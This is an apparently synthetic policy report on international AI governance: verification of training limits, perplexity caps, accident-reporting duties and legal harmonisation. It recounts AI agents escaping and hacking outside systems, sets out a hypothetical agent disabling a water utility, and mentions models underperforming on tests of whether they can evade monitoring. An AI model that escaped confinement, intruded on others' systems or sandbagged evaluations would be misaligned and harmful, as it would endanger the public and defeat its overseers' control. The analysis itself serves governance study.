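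Verification is hard even when a company cooperates. In November 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from getting information that could help them move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, so readers at least knew where they had to trust it.

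Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is useful practice for inspection, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a redacted report from evaluators invited by the company being inspected. Each side would need its own experts at the site and an agreement on what they could see and take home.

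### OpenAI's perplexity limit

A limit on a model's measured ability would avoid some of the problems with counting operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens:

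log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Better predictions lower the figure. Developers usually measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, and also call it pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. He asks developers not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,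 2026).

Perplexity's main advantage is that it reflects better pretraining algorithms as well as more chips, so the limit wouldn't become outdated just because training became more efficient. But inspectors would have to work quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a model series would pass through Pachocki's whole window in about seven weeks.

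Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He shared the company's own loss curve but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's older models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI:

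| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that the measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pachocki had acknowledged that his measure misses progress outside pretraining, and he wanted the limits to include other measurements.

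Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Measuring per character would mostly solve this. A neutral body would also need to test on fresh text, since a model that had memorised the text would score too well. OpenAI tested on its own code, which it could hardly share with every competitor. Even with a fair test, low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that certain models can have very low perplexity on text they predict incorrectly.

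The hardest problem for a treaty that limits perplexity is that a cheater would want its model to score badly, meaning to have high perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable. Inspectors would easily notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Verifying a perplexity limit would therefore require almost as much access as Shavit's reruns.

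Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit because a flawed standard could improve over time. They also warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms during a pause, and could jump ahead if the limit ended or someone broke it. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. This covers more of the danger but isn't easier to verify, because models can underperform on the first two measures and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the third.

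### What inspectors could check now, and what needs a trial

Governments could already make owners declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, at least if the owners didn't go to great lengths to hide them. With the chip makers' help, they could register new chips. They could also send inspectors to declared sites to examine training records and test models, if the companies gave them access. These checks would support a licensing system for the largest training runs, such as the one Bengio proposed to the Security Council.

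Other rules need years of work before they could be verified. Rivals don't yet have unforgeable chip records or a tested way to rerun frontier training without exposing secrets. Even if manufacturers added the features needed for verification to every new chip next year, older chips would remain in use for a long time. No known method could reliably find every hidden cluster of a few hundred chips.

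Export controls are a place to start because officials already need to know where chips are and who uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using these controls to test verification methods for later AI agreements. But a country that checks its own exports doesn't learn whether a rival would accept the same checks inside its own borders.

In a better trial, American and Chinese engineers would agree to try to deceive each other. Each side would run both permitted and forbidden training jobs on a small cluster, and the other side's inspectors would have to identify the forbidden ones from records and reruns. A separate team would try to extract company secrets from everything the inspectors received. If the inspectors caught all of 59 forbidden jobs, they could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 95 per cent of similar ones. They would also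 need to raise few false alarms, because a false accusation could wreck an agreement.

The search for hidden sites needs a separate test, in which searchers look for clusters of 1,000, 3,000 and 30,000 chips disguised as ordinary buildings. If they found only the largest, a limit of 10²⁶ operations might hold for now. After two years of threefold annual progress, though, the limit would no longer stop a hidden cluster from producing a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

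## What states would have to tell each other after an accident

A duty to report accidents would need much less inspection than a limit on AI training, because an accident usually has a victim who notices it. Governments already have to tell each other promptly about nuclear accidents, dangerous outbreaks and air crashes. They have met these obligations unevenly, for reasons that would also apply to AI.

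### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, fallout on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish power station, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, states adopted two treaties at the IAEA in Vienna, one on notification and one on assistance.

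The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when radioactive material may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any state that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then send the information those states need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the content of the release and the weather forecast. The IAEA passes the warning on to its other members. Every party must have a contact point available at all times. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for notification and no penalty, and a state can opt out of having its disputes go to court.

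Under the second treaty, a state that needs help can ask any other party, or the IAEA, for experts and equipment. Nobody has to agree to help, but a state that receives a request must answer promptly.

Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the IAEA on the day it began in March 2011, though South Korea complained weeks later that it had received no warning before Japan released contaminated water into the sea. The worst failure to report came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident, and no state notified the IAEA of one. Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify didn't apply, because the levels in Europe were harmless and the state where an accident happens decides whether it matters to other states.

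### Outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had been slow to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS. National officials must now assess any report of an urgent health event within 48 hours by asking four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
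- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report cases of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza.

The WHO can also act on news reports and rumours. It asks the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked China about it on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the deadline. It was still able to alert its members on 5 January, even though China had not promptly notified it of the cases.

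Honest reporting can harm the country that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

### Air crashes

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention covers accidents, in which people die or suffer serious injuries or an aircraft is badly damaged or missing. It also covers "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable. The state where the event occurred must quickly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. It must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization if the aircraft is large.

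The state of occurrence then leads the investigation, and each of the others may send a representative with access to the evidence. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. When an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, and the preliminary report met the deadline. Americans took part because Boeing had built the aircraft, and French specialists read the flight recorders.

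States almost always report plane crashes, because they are hard to hide, but many never finish investigating them. The airline association IATA found that states had published final reports on just over half of recent accidents. Governments are also less open when they are at fault. Iran denied for three days in January 2020 that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, and did not send the flight recorders to France until July.

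### What AI developers must already report

No treaty requires states to tell each other about AI accidents. The existing duties fall mostly on companies, which report to their own regulators.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
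| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
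| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
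| China, measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI is involved | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator | In force since November 2025 |
| OECD common reporting framework (2025) | Events in which AI leads to harm, or plausibly could | None | None; it is a form with 29 questions, seven of them mandatory | Voluntary |

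The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, indirectly changed the first row. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no new date for Article 73 itself, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are "high-risk" now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission had not issued final guidance on Article 73 by the summer. The Omnibus did not delay the separate duty for the most powerful models.

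The two American laws have a much narrower definition. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage
2. tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
3. loss of control that leads to death or injury
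4. a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

California's list is nearly identical, and it didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required reports when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt. On 18 November, Newsom announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

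Both states also limit the reporting duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even a fatal accident might not be reportable.

Public databases fill some of the gaps. The OECD's incident monitor and the volunteer-run AI Incident Database collect cases mainly from the news. They are useful for studying deepfakes and chatbot failures, which happen in public, but they could not have included the intrusions in Anthropic's test records until Anthropic disclosed them.

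### A water utility in another country

Suppose a company in state A is testing an unreleased agent. The agent escapes and disables the control computers of a water utility in state B, which is neither an EU member nor the United States. About 300,000 people have no running water for three days. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $40 million. The utility can see that the attack came from rented servers abroad, but not who was responsible. The company takes a week to discover that its own agent was responsible, about as long as OpenAI took in July.

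If the attack happens on day 0 and the developer learns of its role on day 7, these are the latest dates for a report:

| Where the developer is | If nobody is hurt | If unsafe water makes people ill | Must anyone tell state B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, following the code | AI Office, day 12 | AI Office, day 12 | No |
| California | Probably no report | Office of Emergency Services, day 22 | No |
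| New York, from 2027 | Probably no report | Department of Financial Services, day 10 | No |
| China | Unclear, because the rules focus on networks in China | Unclear | No |

The European date is day 12 because the agent committed a serious cybersecurity breach. If it had damaged the utility irreversibly, the report would be due on day 9. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so a company that has signed it would find it hard to leave out an incident that happened during a test. But the company could argue that the Act's exemption for research removes the legal duty behind the code.

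California and New York would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority by day 8 if a reportable incident still endangered people's lives. That authority could conceivably be the police in state B, but telling an American agency would probably be enough.

New York's new office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", and the European Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement, but neither has to. A small state is less likely to have such an agreement.

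The EU has a better rule for accidents inside its own borders, since a report under Article 73 normally goes to the country where the harm occurred. The Omnibus weakened this rule for companies that build a high-risk system on their own model. They will report to the AI Office, which must inform the member state where the company or its representative is based. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland caused an accident in Portugal, the AI Office would have to tell Ireland. Portugal would probably also find out through other EU rules on dangerous products and cybersecurity, but state B has no such channels.

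General international law may already require a warning in some cases. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships and deaths among their crews, partly because it had not warned them of mines in its waters. But the court found that Albania must have known about the mines, whereas state A may not know about an accident until its developer reports it.

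### Letting the victim ask first

The WHO's power to ask questions is probably the part of the three systems that would be most useful for AI. The victim of an AI accident may notice it before the responsible government does, as Sweden did with Chernobyl in 1986. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI's staff traced it to their own agents.

In an AI version, state B would send the times of the attack and the server addresses to an international desk. The desk would pass them to every state that hosts frontier developers, and those states would have 24 hours to make the companies search their records and answer. The developer in the example might then identify its agent on day 1 or 2 instead of day 7. It could also stop the agent, which the utility cannot do.

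Each state would need someone available at any hour to receive requests from other states. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cybersecurity incidents, and more than a hundred states have joined it. States could add AI specialists to it faster than they could negotiate a new network, but they would also have to promise to answer requests.

### Severity levels and near misses

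With common severity levels, officials would know which incidents warrant an immediate call. Today, the same attack on a water utility would count as a serious incident under EU rules but probably wouldn't be reportable under California's. The signatories of November's Paris Declaration recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. The European Commission has already said in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that it wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's framework.

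Nuclear regulators rate events from 1 to 7, but the rating can come late. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. A first warning about an AI accident should therefore depend on a few questions that officials can answer quickly, as in the health regulations. They could ask whether the agent has left the network where its operator confined it, whether the operator is unable to stop it, and whether it has reached an essential service or another country. Two yeses would require a call, for example if the agent had escaped and reached an essential service.

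States would need a slower channel for reporting near misses. The EU code calls for near-miss data only when it helps explain an actual serious incident, so it would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' first escapes in May as near misses.

Aviation has shown that people will report near misses if they have a reason to. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, who can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976. A reporting system for AI could begin with one clear category, such as cases where an AI agent enters an outside computer without permission. Anthropic's review of its test records found only six such runs, so the number of reports would probably be manageable.

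### Who could act on a warning

A warning is of little use to a country with nobody to act on it. Low-income countries have only six incident response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank count in Global Issues. The Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so at least three-quarters of them have no team.

The 1986 assistance treaty is a reasonable model for the help states would need. State B could ask for specialists to restore the utility's computers, and the developer's home state could require the company to hand over the agent's records and any passwords the agent had stolen. An AI treaty could make the home state's duty compulsory, because a government may have few engineers to spare but can order a company under its jurisdiction to provide records.

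As in aviation, the state that suffered the accident could lead the investigation, with the developer's home state taking part. Each would have only part of the evidence, since the utility knows what the agent did to its computers and the developer knows what instructions the agent had and how it reasoned. A poor country might prefer to ask a third state to lead, much as Ethiopia asked France to read the flight recorders.

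### Would reports give away secrets?

Companies and governments have good reason to worry about what accident reports reveal. If an AI agent found an unknown flaw in widely used software, a detailed warning to 190 governments would let some of them exploit it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that its intelligence services exploit some of those flaws. A victim may also not want rivals to know how easily an agent shut down its water supply.

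The first warning can leave out most of this. State B needs to know which servers to block, which passwords to change and whether the agent is still active, but not the model's weights or training methods. Details of an unrepaired flaw could go only to the affected state and the software's maker until a repair is available. The nuclear convention already lets a state supply information in confidence, and New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. A government could still leak or misuse a warning, which is a good reason to keep the first message short.

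### Would companies report at all?

A company that reports an accident may face fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has an incentive to decide that the accident was not serious enough to report. Vague rules make this easier. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

Penalties for failing to report are currently too small to change companies' decisions. In New York, the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, and the companies subject to it have yearly revenues above $500 million. Protecting those who report may work better, as it has for pilots. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts this will hold in practice.

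Accepting reports from sources other than the company also helps, because a developer that expects the victim or an employee to come forward has less to gain from keeping quiet. New York will accept reports from the public, and the EU code calls for companies to make reporting easier for users and other outsiders.

None of this helps when a company does not know it has caused an accident. Most of the deadlines run from discovery, which can give a company a reason not to look. New York's rule is better because its 72-hour deadline also starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A request from state B would have a similar effect, since a developer that had received the addresses of the attacking servers could no longer say it had no reason to check.

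## How national AI laws could be made to fit together

Governments wrote their AI laws separately, so the rules for selling an AI model and for reporting accidents differ from country to country. They could bring these laws closer together through the influence of one large market, common standards, mutual recognition, model laws, a treaty, or a body that certifies national regulators.

### One model in four markets

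Suppose a Canadian company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it as a public chatbot in four markets. In December 2026 it would face these rules:

| | EU | United States | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model duties | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | No federal law; California's threshold is 10²⁶ | No compute threshold | No; the threshold is 10²⁶ |
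| Before release | Developer assesses and reduces risks and notifies the AI Office | No federal requirement | Security assessment and registration with the internet regulator | No approval needed |
| Labels on AI output | Machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes | No general federal rule; California has a law for large services | Visible and hidden labels | Notice to users and labels |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for frontier duties at this size | Depends on other laws; regulators can also suspend the service | 30 million won (about $20,000), with a grace period in 2026 |

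The labelling duties overlap most. One design could satisfy most of them, though the hidden label would have to follow a Chinese national standard in China. Duplicate testing could cost more, because no law obliges Chinese or EU regulators to accept tests done for the other.

Few of these duties contradict each other, since a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere or sell separate versions. If it sold separate Chinese and European versions, for example, only the Chinese one would have to uphold "core socialist values". But evaluators who had tested one version would know less about the other.

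A company cannot obey both governments when one demands what the other forbids. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without permission, while the European Commission can fine a developer for refusing an information request. A company that kept its accident records in China might therefore have to break either Chinese or European law. An American order like the one that restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June could also stop a developer from letting European evaluators examine a model.

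The biggest gap in these laws is their coverage of unreleased models. China's rules on generative AI exempt models not offered to the public, lawyers dispute how far the EU's research exemption goes, and the United States has no federal statute on the subject. California requires large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, but only for models above its threshold.

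### When one market's law reaches abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers a foreign system if people use its output in the EU, so a Brazilian firm that ranks job applicants for a German employer has to comply. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU as a contact for regulators. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

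The Brussels effect goes further than this legal reach, because companies may follow EU rules in other markets and other governments may copy them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call the EU's data protection law the clearest example, with effects on company policies and legislation in at least 120 countries.

The influence of EU AI rules abroad depends on what a company can easily vary by country. A company can switch off a feature in Europe or keep a product out. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Safety testing is harder to vary by country, because a company that tests a model for Europe has also tested the same weights for everyone else. The EU will therefore probably have more influence abroad on how developers test models than on what their products do.

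A country without a regulator still gets some of this protection, but it has no vote on the rules. European officials, for example, have little reason to require that AI systems be tested in Kiswahili.

### Standards, mutual recognition and model laws

Technical standards can turn a vague legal duty into a list of things to do. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Auditors can certify a company against it in any country, but they check the company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model.

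EU regulators presume that a company meets requirements of the AI Act if it follows the matching European standards that the Commission has accepted. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing these standards for high-risk systems, and their delays were a main reason why the EU postponed its rules on such systems. They could not simply adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because it focuses on an organisation's own goals, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. A shared standard is therefore of limited use until governments agree on which harms it should prevent.

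Mutual recognition lets two countries keep different rules but accept each other's tests. A laboratory in the exporting country usually tests the product against the importing country's rules, so the exporter needs no second test abroad. The EU's AI Act already lets testing bodies outside the EU assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU.

Regulators can take a long time to trust each other's work, as they did with medicines. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement never fully worked. They began again in 2014, sent officials to observe each other's inspectors, and completed recognition for most human medicines in 2019. Regulators would find it harder to do the same for frontier models, because they disagree on what to test and most of them issue no certificate that another country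 could accept. The testing network's joint exercises are a useful start, but they don't set a pass mark.

A model law is a text that parliaments can copy or adapt. The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, published one on electronic commerce in 1996, and more than 80 states have passed laws based on or influenced by it. In 2024 UNCITRAL added a model law on automated contracts, which covers questions such as whether a contract is valid if software concluded it without a person checking. A model law on frontier AI would help a small justice ministry more than the OECD's or UNESCO's principles do, because the ministry would have much less left to draft. But states can change or omit any part of a model law, and they would still need engineers to enforce it.

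### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU.

States that join the convention must:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and protect elections, courts and public debate
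- adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
- give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to complain and enough information to challenge its decisions
- assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and require testing before first use "where appropriate"
- consider whether to ban uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights
- give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance

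These duties are deliberately broad. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice to the argument in a 2020 feasibility study that detailed rules would be premature, might obstruct innovation and would discourage states from joining. She also finds that negotiators weakened the protection, notably by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly. But she thinks broad duties needn't be weak, because courts could use the principles when they interpret human rights law.

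The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A state must also "address" the risks from other companies' AI, but it may do so either by applying the convention's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the rules through its AI Act. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's own parliamentary assembly urged members to cover companies fully. The assembly had good reason to, because private companies develop almost all frontier models.

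The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI doesn't cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, or report on those activities to the other parties. The activities must still comply with international law, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) goes a little too far in calling this a blanket exemption.

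The research exemption is better drafted than the EU's. It stops applying when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, wherever the test takes place. An agent being tested in a laboratory would arguably lose the exemption if it could access people's private data.

The convention's enforcement is weak, with no court or fines. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Amendments take effect only when every party has accepted them, so the rules could not change as quickly as the ozone treaty's limits.

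The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: 15 of the Council's members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) confirms. Its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three required from member states. Magliveras counted no ratifications in August, which was correct for states but left out the EU.

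Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, the convention could not take effect until 1 April 2027, almost eight years after the Council's governments decided to study the idea. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify it, but gave its officials until the end of 2026 to prepare the necessary legislation for consultation.

Once the convention is in force, a state that is outside the Council and didn't help negotiate it can join only if invited, and every existing party must agree to the invitation. Kenya could therefore apply the same principles at home but have no seat at the conference that interprets them.

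### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would put trade behind the rules. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much likelier to achieve their aims. Their proposed International AI Organization would work in four steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies the state, not its companies.
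3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling chips to those states.
4. In a stricter version, a state must adopt these bans to receive its own certificate.

The fourth step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions: every government would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Because the bans would already be in national law, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. But the paper acknowledges that if one key market left, others might follow and the stricter version could collapse.

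States could meet the standards by licensing large data centres, frontier models and the companies that train them. The report suggests 10²⁴ operations as an example threshold for models, but a regulator that used it today would have to license many more models than in 2023.

Since national regulators would deal with the companies, the United States would not have to show foreign inspectors its developers' secrets. That is a large advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA. But certifiers would have to judge a regulator without seeing everything it sees, so they might not notice if a government passed a good law and then enforced it leniently against its national champion.

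States without regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, while their own courts would impose the penalties. Of the options discussed here, only this one would supply the engineers these states lack, although someone would have to pay for them.

### Aviation audits and the money-laundering lists

The proposal is modelled partly on two existing systems for assessing states. The aviation organisation ICAO audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports, and the United States runs its own assessments against ICAO's standards. American officials downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. ICAO also helps states that fall short. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

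Trager and colleagues point out that airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft probably explain much of that improvement. Trager and colleagues also think governments could agree on the AI organisation's structure within six months, since 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month in 1944. But ICAO, the aviation agency created by the convention, did not begin compulsory audits of states until 1999, so checking that states comply could take much longer to set up.

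The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts states with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks in member countries then treat business with those states as risky. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations reportedly rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. These figures measure laws more than results. FATF found that many countries still enforced their new laws poorly, and nobody knows how much money criminals launder.

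Listing can be harsh on poor countries. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that joining the grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. An AI organisation could cause similar harm if it cut off a country's chips because the government had no AI regulator, even though nobody there was training frontier models. It could avoid this by certifying such countries automatically until they had a large data centre.

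The more serious problem is that import bans work best against countries that depend on their customers' money more than the customers depend on their products. If the United States stayed uncertified, members would have to give up many of the best models or ignore their own ban.

Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris declaration would put the pressure on companies. He counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among its supporters, according to allAfrica. Governments could set this condition without creating an organisation, but a company could sign the loosely worded declaration and change very little. France also could not easily act alone, since the EU controls trade policy and the AI Act limits the rules member states may add. A better condition would be a specific duty, such as keeping monitoring on during tests of hacking ability.

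### Would trade law allow a ban?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally treat the same product differently depending on which member it comes from. They can make an exception for a measure that is necessary for a goal such as protecting life or health and doesn't discriminate arbitrarily. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans they propose would probably meet this test if they reduced the risks effectively, especially since WTO rules encourage members to follow international standards.

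The second and fourth points are harder to satisfy than this suggests. A customs officer can see where a car was made but not which model wrote its brake software, so a ban on all goods that "embody" foreign AI might achieve little. An importing country could often test one model itself instead of banning every model from the same state. A ban on direct access to uncertified models through cloud services would be easier to enforce and defend.

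The WTO has already judged a similar scheme. From 1996 the United States banned shrimp imports from all countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's appeals court accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it, because it had required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted comparably effective programmes, offered technical help and opened talks with the Asian states. In 2001 the court upheld the revised scheme.

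An AI ban would probably need the same features. Members would have to accept other countries' laws that work as well as their own, even if the laws look different, and give every country a fair chance to qualify.

Governments could also invoke national security, for which WTO rules give them more freedom. But a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could check whether there was a real emergency in international relations, and ordinary concern about AI safety might not qualify. The rules may not constrain governments for now, because a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which currently cannot hear cases.

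### How the options compare

| Option | Speed | Coverage | Enforceability | States without regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law abroad | In force now | Models and output used in the EU | Strong, with fines and market bans | Some free protection, no vote |
| Common standards | Years for each standard | Anyone who adopts them | Weak unless laws or customers require them | Can use them, but few can help write them |
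| Mutual recognition | Years of building trust | Countries with trusted testers | Each country keeps its own penalties | Mostly left out |
| Model law | Quick to draft, slower to pass | Countries that adopt it | Depends on national courts | Saves drafting, provides no staff |
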